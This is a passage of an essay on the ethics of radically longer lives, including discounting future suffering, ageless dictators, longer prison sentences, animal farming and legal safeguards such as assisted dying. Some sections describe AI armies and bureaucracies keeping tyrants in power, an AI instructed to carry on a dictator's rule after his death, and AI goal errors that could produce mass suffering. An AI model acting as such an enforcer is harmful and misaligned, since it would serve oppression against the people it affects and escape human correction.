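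Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a gentler ending would make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. For about half of 682 patients, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients rated the pain of the final minutes at 1.7 out of ten, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. The length of the procedure had almost no connection with how bad it seemed afterwards (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match).

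In the same trial, patients' ratings followed the average pain (0.56) more closely than the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33), so memory doesn't depend only on peaks and endings. The trial also doesn't show that people prefer more pain, because the modified procedures were only about a minute longer on average and hurt slightly less per minute. The cold-water experiment is much better evidence of such a preference. A later review of many such studies, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), found that the peak and the end have a large effect on how people judge an experience, and a larger one than its length.

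This raises the question of whose judgement should count, that of the person in pain or that of the same person looking back. Patients who had tried both versions of a procedure might choose the longer one again, and we usually trust people who have experienced both options. Yet few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the question has a simple answer. Armitage thinks that doctors fail to respect a patient's autonomy if they prolong a painful procedure to improve the memory of it without telling the patient, and that telling the patient might spoil the effect.

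A strong reason not to judge suffering by memory alone is that a torturer could then undo all the harm by wiping the victim's memory every evening. But memories are also experiences, and bad ones can hurt for a long time. Someone who lives for a thousand years after a painful illness could spend far longer remembering it than having it, so a little extra pain might be worth it if a gentler ending left a less painful memory. The sensible rule is to count the pain when it happens and the memory each time it comes back.

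This also means we should be careful with what very old people might one day tell us about their lives. A person of 900 who calls an earlier century of misery bearable may be judging mainly by how it ended. People trapped in misery never get even the consolation of looking back on it from a better time. The experiments are only a rough guide here, since they lasted minutes, and Kahneman and colleagues expect length to matter more when an episode lasts much longer than people thought it would.

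### Discounting future agony

People neglect how long past pain lasted, and they tend to care less about pain far in the future. The 3% discount rate in Bostrom's models represents pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. The rate doesn't include the chance of dying first, which the models count separately.

Discounting changes the trap calculation a great deal. Keep the 10% chance that a launch kills everyone, but let the 40 and 1,400 years shrink to their discounted values of 18.2 and 32.6. If s is again the chance of a trap, k its severity and D its discounted length, a launch is better than no launch when

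(0.9 − s) × 32.6 − s × k × D > 18.2

D is 18.2 for a trap that lasts 40 years on average and 32.6 for one that lasts 1,400. The table shows the highest chance of a trap at which a launch is still worthwhile.

| How bad each year in the trap is | Trap lasts 40 years | Trap lasts 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels 1 good year (k = 1) | 22% | 17% |
| Cancels 10 good years (k = 10) | 5.2% | 3.1% |
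| Cancels 100 good years (k = 100) | 0.6% | 0.3% |

With discounting, the limit depends far more on how bad the trap is than on how long it lasts. A trap 35 times as long lowers the limit by less than half, while a trap ten times as bad cuts it to between a quarter and a ninth of what it was. Without discounting, length made a large difference, with limits of 68% and 8% for k = 10.

Discounting lowers all of these limits on acceptable risk, although it might be expected to make people more willing to risk future agony. This is because it also reduces the value of the good outcome, while the first few decades of inescapable agony keep most of their weight.

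Some reasons for discounting the future are sound. A person may not live to enjoy a future good, and money is worth less to people who expect to be richer. Neither reason shows that pain itself matters less when it comes later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about how very old alien civilisations might behave, similarly says that it can make sense to discount the price of goods, but perhaps not wellbeing itself. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) compares distance in time with distance in space. If a life doesn't matter less because it is far away, it's hard to see why being far in the future should make it matter less.

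If future suffering is discounted at 3% a year, torturing one person today is about as bad as torturing three million people for the same length of time 500 years from now. Few people would defend that as a moral judgement. Discounting may come closer to describing how someone feels about their *own* distant future, and one could argue that people are entitled to take risks with their own lives.

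Richard Ngo's essay *Is death bad?* discusses Parfit's view that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. At 900, you might share so few memories and goals with your 30-year-old self that the two of you would be almost strangers. On this view, the 30-year-old has some reason to care less about what happens at 900. But that doesn't make agony at 900 less important. If the 900-year-old is nearly another person, risking their torture for your own benefit is more like harming somebody else than being careless with your own health. Parfit concluded that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

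Longer lives might also change how impatient people are. Kuruc and Manley cite evidence that people make more sacrifices for their future where they can expect to live longer. They may do this because they are more likely to be alive to benefit, rather than because they care more about later years as such. Either way, a discount rate that suits people with 40 years left to live may not suit people with 1,400.

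A chance of escape is different from discounting. Suppose nobody discounts the future, but people in the trap have an extra 3% chance each year of getting out or dying. The trap then lasts only about 33 years on average, while the good life still lasts 1,400. The tolerable chance of a trap at k = 10 rises from 8% to 71%. Someone who feels that a trap far in the future isn't worth worrying about because "something would turn up" is therefore predicting how traps end. That prediction needs evidence, and a captor with good control over the future might prevent both escape and death.

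### One long life or several short ones

The same number of years can be divided among more or fewer people. Ngo compares x people who live for y years each with x/n people who live for n × y years each. For example, twenty people could live for 70 years each, one after another, or one person could live for 1,400 years. The population at any moment and the total number of years lived are the same in both cases, so total suffering is higher with long lives only if their years contain more suffering than the years of the shorter lives they replace.

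Longer lives could be better or worse on average. Ngo cites Anders Sandberg's point that people who live longer spend a smaller share of their lives in early childhood and in the ill health of old age. There would also be far fewer deaths to suffer and mourn. But a smaller share of a long life would be new and exciting. Ngo thinks this matters more if we care about achievements than if we care about how people feel. Winning a second Olympic gold medal is probably less satisfying than winning the first, but people report being happiest in about their seventies.

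Even when the totals are equal, the suffering can fall very differently. Take a world with room for 1,000 people, and suppose that one person in twenty has severe pain for life. Over 1,400 years, with short lives, 1,000 people suffer for 70 years each. With long lives, 50 people suffer for 1,400 years each. Both come to 70,000 years of pain. Someone who simply adds up the years will see no difference, but many people would find the second worse, because 50 people bear so much of it and have no end to look forward to. (They would also have much longer to wait for a cure, which could make the total smaller.)

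Ngo gets a constant population by assuming that every couple has exactly two children, however long they live, but the age at which they have them also matters. If people still had children at about 30, each generation would be as large as the last but would live much longer, so the population would grow. To keep it constant, people who lived twenty times as long would also have to wait about twenty times as long to have children.

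Kuruc and Manley therefore think that longer lives would mostly add years without replacing anyone. They consider a treatment that delays ageing by 20 years, and assume that it doesn't change the length of the final decline. If births don't change, the same number of people live longer, and the population ends up about 25% larger. They don't expect this to crowd out births, because the United Nations forecasts that the world's population will peak by 2086 and then fall. If everyone had the treatment in 2050, the peak would only move to around 2100.

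Kuruc and Manley also expect the added years to be good ones. Twenty more healthy years would make a typical working life 50% longer, so there would be more workers for each person who depends on them. They say this alone would raise average income by 25%, although their figures (50% more output for 25% more people) give 20%.

Their picture seems more realistic than Ngo's for an extra 20 years, but this is less certain for 1,400. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, a population with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would eventually level off at about 180 billion. Births may well fall, and AI might make it possible to support that many people. If it doesn't, or if governments limit births to save space, longer lives really would leave room for fewer new ones.

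The main moral views treat the two cases like this:

| View | Long lives displace births | The same people live more years |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | Good for living people whose added years are worth having | Also good for them |
| Impersonal, adding up all wellbeing | Neutral if old and new lives are equally good per year | Good if the added years have a positive weight |
| Suffering-focused | Neutral if each year has the same suffering, or worse if suffering is concentrated in fewer people | Bad if only suffering counts, but often good if other things count too |

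Which case is true matters a great deal on the impersonal view, but little on the person-affecting view, because there the children who would never exist have no claim. Ngo is drawn to both views. He sees his own death as the worst thing that will ever happen to him, but he also thinks it's quite plausible that more people living shorter lives would be better than fewer living longer ones.

Kuruc and Manley ask us to imagine that humans had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer than they do now. Nobody would then suggest making people age 20 years earlier for some supposed benefit, such as giving life more meaning. Making room for more births would be unlikely to win more support. Someone who adds up all wellbeing can reply that shortening lives would also cause fear and grief, which partly explains our reaction. But most of us would probably object even without the fear and grief,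 because we think people who already exist have a special claim to go on living.

Suffering-focused views don't necessarily imply that longer lives are worse. Knutsson and Vinding point out that someone who stays alive may prevent more suffering than they undergo. Many suffering-focused views also give some weight to happiness, or hold that death harms people who want to live. Only a view on which only suffering matters has to treat an ordinary added year as a loss, and only if the person doesn't relieve enough suffering in others to offset their own.

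Kuruc and Manley go further and argue that longer lives help even if bad lives get extra weight. They compare a life to a hand of cards in which diamonds count against you and the other suits count for you. A small hand might easily have a negative total, but a large one almost never will. Similarly, if most experiences are good, a longer life is more likely to be good overall.

This works only if the years are independent of one another, like separately drawn cards. Suppose that each decade has a 40% chance of being bad and a 60% chance of being good by the same amount. If the decades are independent, about 29% of 70-year lives contain more bad decades than good ones, compared with less than 1% of 1,400-year lives. But if the first decade determines all the rest, 40% of lives are bad at either length, and the bad long lives contain twenty times as much misery as the bad short ones. Real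 lives fall somewhere in between. Many people recover from chronic pain or depression, but others are trapped in conditions that stay bad decade after decade.

In their argument, Kuruc and Manley also judge each life as a whole, so good years can make up for bad ones. In the earlier example, 50 terrible years followed by 1,350 good ones made a very good life. Some suffering-focused philosophers would instead judge each moment separately, so later happiness would do nothing for the person who is suffering now.

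The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the difference with a trip to the beach. Someone walks barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea and finds the swim well worth the pain. If a computer instead created the painful and pleasant moments separately, with no memory or anticipation to connect them, it would be much less clear that the pleasure made up for the pain. A very long life could resemble either case. If you reach 1,000, remember your 50 terrible years and are glad you carried on, you are like the swimmer. If you have forgotten them and become someone quite different, the person who suffered may never have received anything in return.

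## Harm to others from longer lives

People who live to 900 could harm others even if they are healthy, glad to be alive and free to die whenever they like. In *Against immortality?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) agrees that almost every death is a tragedy for the person who dies, but he isn't sure that a society without death would be a good one. He doesn't want to press an imaginary button that would have ended ageing and disease 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago. He especially worries about dictators. Many have died of natural causes, and if they had lived on, one of them might have conquered the world and kept control of it.

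### Rulers who don't age

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about how long people might live. Xi said that people could soon reach 150, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and 'Immortality'* (2025) quotes Putin's interpreter as saying that repeated organ transplants could let people live "younger and younger". Semafor says this probably wouldn't work, because ageing affects the whole body.

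Putin has put state money into life extension. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Israeli newspaper Globes in July 2026, describes a $26 billion longevity project that has become a Kremlin priority. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that an institute run by a close friend of Putin's helped set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Earlier rulers had cruder methods. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* mentions Chinese emperors who drank elixirs that probably contained lead, and Kim Il-Sung of North Korea, who received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

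A dictator's death in office usually does not free the country from dictatorship. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die* (2016), the same regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. Of the regimes that fell in the first year, 30% gave way to democracy, or about three of the 79 cases. When leaders left through coups, revolts, term limits or other means, about a quarter of countries were democracies a year later.

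Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by noting that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind people who had chosen to support him, and who can keep their privileges by quickly agreeing on a successor. Regimes built around one man are more fragile, but only 22% of these collapsed when he died, compared with 6% of regimes with strong institutions.

Despite these figures, a ruler's death could still make a difference. Coups and revolts are ways of bringing regimes down, so we would expect more regimes to fall after them. A ruler who doesn't die stays in office, so the useful comparison is between the year after a death and an ordinary year of his rule, which the study doesn't make. The study also tracks whether regimes fall, but how harshly a regime treats people may matter more to those living under it. After Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party stayed in charge, but the new leaders released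 more than a million prisoners within months.

Stalin's case is fairly typical in this respect. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that in dictatorships since the Cold War, repression tends to ease in the five years after a ruler leaves, most of all when he had ruled for at least twenty years and concentrated power in himself. They suspect that this is partly a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. This pattern is worrying if a ruler's reign has no natural end. Among rulers with such long reigns and personal power who were 65 or older, half died in office, and democracy followed only 8% of departures of any kind.

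In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a paper presented in 2025, Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of elected leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise to better medicine and better methods of keeping power, and links it to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Unlike an ageless dictator, however, an old one expects to die soon. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, finds that growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens. An ageless ruler might therefore manage the economy better than an ageing one, though he could spend the proceeds on his police.

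### When nobody can depose them

Using records of past leaders, Anders Sandberg estimates that dictators who didn't age would rule for only about four years longer than the current average of about twelve, because rivals and rebels remove most of them before old age would. Commenters on *Forever Leaders*, an online post about undying dictators, cite this figure against the post. One of them replies that individual cases vary widely around the average. Eternal youth would not have helped Bachir Gemayel, the Lebanese president-elect who was assassinated within weeks of his election, but it might have kept Stalin in power for decades longer.

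Sandberg's estimate also assumes that rulers remain as easy to remove as they were in the past, and the table shows what happens if they become harder to remove. Without ageing, rulers would stay in power for an average of 16 years, which corresponds to a one-in-16 chance of losing power each year. Ageing must add a one-in-48 chance to bring the average down to 12 years. In the bottom row, the chance of overthrow falls to one in 1,000 a year, and an ageless ruler also has Bostrom's one-in-1,400 chance of dying from an accident or a similar cause.

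| Average length of rule | Ruler ages | Ruler doesn't age |
|---|---|---|
| Overthrow as likely as now | 12 years | 16 years |
| Overthrow very unlikely | 46 years | 580 years |

Real risks don't stay constant like this, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A cure for ageing would barely lengthen the rule of someone who can still be deposed, and protection against overthrow would lengthen it only until he died of old age. With both, he could rule for centuries, and if the risks did stay constant, nearly one such ruler in five would last more than a thousand years.

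Similarly, Cotton-Barratt doubts that we could tell from the historical data if 2% of dictators worked out how to hold their country for a thousand years. With the figures in the table, if 2% of ageless dictators were well protected, they would account for over 40% of all the years that ageless dictators ruled.

AI could provide that protection. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that protests usually succeed when the security forces refuse to defend the ruler. A robot army might never refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters, and that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones. AI could also search huge amounts of data for dissenters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government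 and finds that features such as centralised data and weak oversight can strengthen authoritarian control, even in democracies and even when the AI is neither accurate nor advanced.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A regime can't punish a disloyal machine, and if machines take people's jobs, the regime will have many more idle and angry citizens. The first point is a good one as long as alignment remains unsolved. The second is weaker, because workers whom nobody needs can't bring down a government by striking.

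A ruler may not need a cure for ageing if he can rely on AI to continue his rule after his death. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2005 Econlib post, writes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Life extension would help by making succession unnecessary. But 80,000 Hours describes another solution, in which a dictator gives an AI control of the army and the police and tells it to pursue the same goals after he dies. Life extension therefore matters most if AI becomes good enough to protect a ruler before he trusts it to replace him.

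### Longer punishments

In 2013, a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka to at least thirty years in prison for his murder. They had starved and beaten him. Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, calls the sentence "almost laughably inadequate" and considers how technology could make such punishments more severe. A court could order life extension along with life imprisonment, so that a life sentence lasted several hundred years. If a prisoner's mind could be uploaded to a computer and run a million times faster, the prisoner could serve a thousand years in about eight and a half hours. Roache also suggests robot guards, since prisons now have to keep inmates fairly content to protect their staff. She later added a note saying that she wants a debate about these methods but doesn't advocate them.

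A longer life in prison might not be a punishment. One of Roache's readers points out that most convicts fight to avoid execution even when the alternative is life imprisonment, so extra centuries might be a gift. In a follow-up quoted on the blog Afflictor, Roache herself asks whether a 300-year sentence would be more or less severe than a present-day life sentence. If everyone else could have the life-extending treatment, withholding it from prisoners might be the harsher punishment, and Roache agrees that this would probably be inhumane.

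Another reader objects that governments don't need new technology to be cruel. Whips, racks and starvation diets still work, and Britain rejects them because it thinks they are wrong. That is a strong reason to doubt that a decent state would adopt torture by life extension. But where a state already tortures people, old age still limits how long it can torture each victim.

Sentences could also become longer by accident. Sandberg, commenting on Roache's post, expects that people may come to regard life extension as a human right. Prisoners would then receive it too, and sentences imposed with a normal lifespan in mind would become far harsher than the judge intended. More than 50,000 Americans are serving life without parole. If they all lived for another 1,400 years under the same sentences, together they would spend over 70 million years in prison.

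Some people fear that this harm would be deliberate. One forum commenter expects dictators to use life extension for endless torture, because the threat would frighten everyone else into obedience, and complains that most people don't believe this. Their disbelief is partly justified, because someone who isn't deterred by the threat of forty years of torture is unlikely to be deterred by a forty-first. A ruler who cared only about obedience would therefore gain little from torturing people for centuries. A vengeful ruler might want to do so anyway, and robot guards and cheap medicine would make it easier.

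### Attitudes that die with people

A less dramatic worry is that people rarely change their minds, and society improves because the old die and the young replace them. *On "Friendly" Immortality*, a LessWrong forum post from around 2011, gives the example of 180-year-olds who can still vote. They would have been about 90 when American women won that right, and many of them might still think opposing slavery is rather progressive.

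Survey evidence partly supports this. In a forum debate on the long-term effects of anti-ageing research, one participant quoted an analysis of eight questions about public opinion. It found that on six of them, generational replacement explained more of the change than people changing their minds did. On average, the effect of replacement was about twice as large. If replacement is responsible for two-thirds of moral change, a society with no deaths and hardly any births would change at a third of the present speed, so a shift in opinion that now takes 50 years would take 150.

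With more births, the effect would be much smaller. At today's birth rate, people born from now on would outnumber everyone now alive in just over 60 years, even if nobody died. But these younger people might not have the money or the senior jobs. A LessWrong commenter imagines competing with a 172-year-old John D. Rockefeller, still sharp, at the head of a clan of 150. Today's heirs and deputies mostly wait for their elders to retire or die, and the commenter expects some of them to turn to murder if their elders no longer do either.

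On the other two questions in the analysis, gay marriage and cannabis, opinion shifted mostly because people changed their minds. Ageless people might change their minds more often than today's elderly do. One of Cotton-Barratt's commenters blames much of the loss of curiosity in old age on inflammation in the brain, which an anti-ageing treatment could reverse. Another replies that people become slow to change their moral and political views long before their minds decline. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* argues that people should stop saying others must die for society to progress unless they can provide evidence. The survey analysis covers only people who age, so it can't settle whether ageless people would be more open to change.

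A deeper objection is that change isn't always progress. Woodrow Wilson's government expanded segregation in the American civil service in 1913, after many of the people who had fought to end slavery had died. Students committed much of the violence in China's Cultural Revolution. In the debate on anti-ageing research, a moral anti-realist, who thinks there are no moral facts for later generations to discover, described moral change as drift. The early communists also expected their grandchildren to agree with them, so such confidence doesn't show that a change is progress. On this view, longer lives would slow down bad changes as well as good ones, and nobody can say in advance which effect would matter more.

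Another participant in that debate expects younger people to care more about animals, particularly if they grow up eating plant-based or cultured meat, because eating animals seems to make people care less about them. If that is right, longer-lived people who formed their eating habits before those alternatives existed could delay factory farming reform for a long time.

### Animals per added year of life

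The world kills more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, about ten per person, and most of them are chickens. At that rate, someone with 40 years left will account for about 400 animals, and someone with 1,400 years left about 14,000. Including farmed fish would probably more than double both figures. The average American eats about 25 land animals a year, so the totals would be higher still if people in rich countries got life-extending treatment first.

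To weigh this against the value of a human year, we need to know how long the animals live. Farms hold more than 30 billion land animals at any moment, or about four per person, so an extra year of human life goes with about four years of animal life. If the human year is worth +1, the animals' suffering cancels it out when each animal year is worth −0.25. The value of an animal year depends on how bad the animals' lives are and how much their suffering matters compared with ours. For someone who thinks a year in a chicken shed is a hundredth as bad as a good human year is good, the suffering offsets 4% of the benefit, while someone who thinks it is half as bad would see every added human year as a net loss.

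The extra animals are only extra if longer lives raise the population. If they mean fewer births instead, the same number of people eat the same number of animals. In Kuruc and Manley's scenario of 20 more healthy years, the population grows by about 25%, which at today's rates means about 20 billion more land animals killed every year. (More people may also leave less room for wild animals, many of which may have bad lives, so the overall effect on animals is unclear.)

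Cultured meat could also replace farmed meat entirely. If that happened in 50 years, the person with 1,400 years left would account for 500 animals, only 100 more than the person who would have died after 40 years. Whether this happens matters more for animals than anything medicine does to the human lifespan. People might not have to change their minds about animals for it to happen, if the new meat is cheaper and tastes as good.

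Ordinary medicine raises the same problem. A doctor who cures a five-year-old's pneumonia may give the child 70 more years, in which the child will eat about 700 animals. The child might also grow up to be a tyrant. Hardly anyone concludes that doctors should withhold antibiotics, and it would be strange to accept this reasoning only when the patient is old. Most of us think we should reform farming and restrain tyrants while still treating the sick. This answer is convincing for animals, where each added year does about as much harm as the last. It's less convincing for tyrants, because much longer lives could let one person hold power for 500 years, which antibiotics have never made possible.

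### Whether to wait

Cotton-Barratt would gladly press a button that made lives 10% or 50% longer, but he hesitates at making them a hundred times longer. He would probably like to live in a world without death eventually, though he suspects that society should first become mature enough to handle it.

His commenters disagree about how much harm such a delay would do. One says that waiting 200 years would condemn billions of people to die early, a terrible mistake if it only cut the risk of permanent totalitarianism from 0.4% to 0.39%. Those percentages are invented, but they help clarify the disagreement. At today's rate, about 12 billion people would die in 200 years, most of them from ageing. If a life under permanent tyranny is as great a loss as an early death, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points outweighs those deaths only if the tyranny would blight more than 120 trillion lives.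 Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore not wait. The impersonal view also counts future lives, and with whole galaxies at stake there could be far more than 120 trillion of them. Cotton-Barratt answers along these lines.

The same commenter argues that a cure would also save great scientists and reformers, who far outnumber would-be dictators, cooperate better and are less likely to be murdered. Cotton-Barratt replies that dictators would target these people first. Another commenter adds that destroying things is easier than building them, and that power is easier to win and keep without scruples. Both replies weaken the idea that the reformers' greater numbers alone would protect everyone, especially if one side controlled an automated army.

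The best challenge to Cotton-Barratt comes from a commenter who thinks research will add a year here and there instead of abolishing death all at once. The commenter imagines a button that gives everybody one more year of youthful life, which society could press once a year while watching the effects. Most people would surely press it the first time. A second button takes a year away, and anyone who would press neither has to explain why people now live for exactly the right length of time. Cotton-Barratt replies that he is very unsure what would be best, and that he was objecting more to the rhetoric of "defeating death" than to the research. Gradual progress makes it easier to notice problems early, but this helps less if AI compresses a century of medical progress into a decade, or if the harm comes from a ruler whom nobody can remove by the time they notice.

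Longer lives might also make people behave better. Someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has selfish reasons to care about the climate, engineered diseases and war. One commenter compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by betraying the other. Betrayal is the better choice in a single game, but cooperation can be better when the players expect to keep meeting, because a player who has been cheated can retaliate later. Farm animals and prisoners can't retaliate, so the prospect of a long future gives people no selfish reason to treat them well.

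### Which harms could become s-risks

On Earth alone, neither farming nor imprisonment comes close to the scale of an s-risk. If people lived for 1,400 years, today's birth rate would eventually produce a population of 180 billion. If they all ate as people do now, farms would hold about 720 billion land animals at a time. By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figures, there are already about 80 trillion wild vertebrates. Animal farming would have to spread to many other planets to exceed the suffering in Earth's past.

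Punishment could reach a much larger scale with uploaded minds. A million copies running a million times faster than a human brain would together live through a trillion years of imprisonment in one calendar year. Longer human lives would contribute to this only if they kept the person who ordered the punishment in power.

Long-lived rulers are therefore the most plausible link between life extension and s-risks. A government that lasted for centuries could decide how people settle space and whether digital minds have any rights. 80,000 Hours warns that an oppressive state might use such minds in ways that make them suffer. The organization puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Only part of that risk would come from longer lives, since an AI successor could also keep a regime in place after its dictator died.

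Fixed attitudes could matter in the same way if the people who first stop ageing also decide how to treat digital minds. They grew up with computers that were only tools, and might never accept that a program can suffer. But younger generations wouldn't necessarily be kinder. As one participant in the debate on anti-ageing research pointed out, people who have had robot servants since childhood may see little reason to give them rights.

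## Safeguards against prolonged suffering

Most of the bad outcomes considered so far would be much less frightening if people could leave them, so an obvious safeguard is to guarantee people a way out in advance.

### The right to leave

Cryonics customers have thought a lot about safeguards against prolonged suffering, because they have to settle the terms before they are frozen. The opening post of *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* proposes an "out-clause" in which the customer lists the circumstances in which they would rather stay dead, such as a malevolent dictator's army being about to take over the world. If one arises, the cryonics organisation takes the brain out of storage while it still can.

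Commenters on the post identified several ways the clause could fail. An AI might seize control too quickly for anyone to act, or a new law might forbid the staff to end the preservation. Staff might misread a vague instruction, and after thousands of years they might not know the language it was written in. Following the clause could also destroy someone who would have been glad to wake up later, so one commenter recommends postponing revival until things improve. Postponement keeps the chance of a good future, but the dictator could still find the brain.

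The forum post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* calls for revival only where the revived person would have a right to die. The writer fears a well-meaning society that forbids suicide more than an indifferent one, which probably wouldn't revive anyone. A commenter quotes a reply from Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, saying that most of its members file a statement of revival preferences but that it can't guarantee anyone will follow it.

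Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* promise "good faith efforts" to respect the choices members make in an addendum to their contract. But Alcor keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to comply, and can amend the agreement on 30 days' notice. The American Cryonics Society's consent form leaves revival to the society's judgement of what is feasible and in the person's best interests. These terms don't amount to a right to leave, though they are understandable, since nobody can promise how strangers will behave in 200 years.

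#### Assisted-dying law in 2026

For people who are already alive, the nearest precedent is assisted dying. In July 2026, France's National Assembly voted 291 to 241 to allow it (Corbet and Petrequin, *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*, 2026). The law appeared in the official gazette on 19 August (RTL, *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*, 2026), and Lombard expects it to come into use in 2027 (*Lois sur la fin de vie*, 2026). An assisted-dying law in Illinois took effect in September (Associated Press, *She lived to see ‘Deb’s law’ take effect*, 2026), bringing the number of American states with such laws to 13, plus Washington DC, by KFF Health News's count.

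British lawmakers were more divided. The Scottish Parliament rejected an assisted dying bill by 69 votes to 57 in March, according to *End of the road?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. MPs rejected one for England and Wales by 286 to 270 in September, according to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*. Jersey's law received royal assent, and Bailey (2026), in *Jersey’s assisted dying law granted Royal Assent ahead of planned 2027 launch*, expects a service there next year. The Isle of Man's law followed in October, but assisted deaths won't begin there soon, according to Christian Today's *Isle of Man assisted suicide bill receives Royal Assent*. Corbet and Petrequin cite estimates that around 300 million people have access to assisted dying, which is less than 4% of the world's population.

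Many of these laws depend on how close the patient is to death, which would be a bad test if ageing could be cured. The defeated English bill covered adults with fewer than six months to live. The French law requires an incurable, life-threatening illness and constant suffering, according to Reuters' *French parliament adopts landmark assisted-dying bill* (2026). If the woman with nerve pain had taken the cure, she would fail both tests because she would be in no danger of dying, even though she might suffer for centuries rather than the few months that today's terminal patients face.

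Some countries have rules that would suit her better. Reuters' *The legal status of assisted dying in different countries* (2026) describes Dutch law as covering "unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement", and Belgian law as including psychiatric conditions. Canada extended its law in 2021 to people whose deaths were not reasonably foreseeable. But even the Dutch test would be hard to apply to a patient with 1,400 years ahead of her, since a doctor could always say that someone will eventually find a treatment. A better test might be whether she has waited long enough to give treatment a fair chance. A waiting period would also protect people whose wish to die comes from a temporary illness.

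People who can no longer say what they want are harder to help. According to the Merck Manuals, an American living will takes effect only when the patient has lost the capacity to decide and has a condition listed in state law, usually a terminal illness or permanent unconsciousness. Someone with severe dementia and the rejuvenated body of a 20-year-old might be neither terminally ill nor permanently unconscious. Cerminara and Kadis warn that people who rely on such documents risk having their wishes ignored. Dutch law lets doctors act on a written request for euthanasia that a patient made before developing dementia.

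Safeguards against abuse can also prevent people from ending their suffering. New York requires a recorded request for medical aid in dying and allows only the patient to administer the drug. The Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026) points out that people with the nerve disease ALS often lose both their speech and the use of their hands.

#### When the captor controls the exit

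These safeguards don't help a prisoner whose captor decides who may die, and the trap calculation can show how much that matters. Suppose again that a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that some of the survivors get 1,400 bad years. For nine in ten of them, each bad year cancels one good year, and for the tenth it cancels 100. A launch is then worthwhile if a person's chance of landing in this group is below 7.3%. If the nine have a right to leave and use it after one year, the limit rises only to 7.9%, because 92% of the suffering in the first case falls on the tenth person, who still can't leave.

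The right to leave is still well worth having because it spares nine in ten victims more than a thousand bad years each, but it shouldn't make anyone much more willing to risk the worst outcomes.

### Limits on sentences and forced survival

Longer lives would make life sentences longer, so the simplest reform is to state sentences in years. Norway's maximum is 21 years for most crimes, though its courts can repeatedly extend the detention of prisoners they consider dangerous. In 2013, in *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that even prisoners serving whole-life terms must have a prospect of release and a review of their sentence. It noted broad international support for holding the first review within 25 years. A review after 25 years would protect prisoners just as well if they could live to 1,000.

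Legislatures could convert existing life sentences before life extension becomes available to prisoners. They could also measure sentences by the time a prisoner experiences, so that nobody could make an uploaded mind serve a thousand years in an afternoon. Many voters would object because they think some criminals deserve to suffer for as long as possible. DiGiovanni suggests arguing publicly against pure retribution, the idea that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer.

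The law could also forbid extending a person's life against their will. Cerminara and Kadis explain that Americans already have the right to refuse even life-sustaining treatment. If a treatment for ageing had to be repeated, people could stop taking it and would then age and eventually die, but a single permanent treatment would not give them that choice.

Governments already override this right for some prisoners. The US military force-fed hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay, although the World Medical Association says it is never acceptable to force-feed prisoners who are competent to refuse. A ruler who tortures prisoners also won't release them just because a review is due. So these limits would work best in states that respect their own courts, where the main danger is that sentences get longer without anyone intending it.

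### Work on AI itself

If the protection that rights offer depends on who enforces them, the worst cases have to be prevented earlier, while people can still influence how powerful AI works and who controls it. S-risk researchers have focused on three dangers.

#### Near misses

A near miss is dangerous because an AI that has learned what suffering is could, through a small error, pursue it instead of preventing it. One proposed remedy, hyperexistential separation, is to design AI so that no single mistake can lead from its intended goals to a world worse than extinction. For example, an AI that only designs drugs doesn't need a complete theory of what people dread.

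Another idea is to give the AI a decoy, something harmless that it ranks as worse than any suffering. If a bug reversed its goals, it would fill the world with the decoy instead of pain. But an AI without the bug might let people suffer in order to prevent the decoy.

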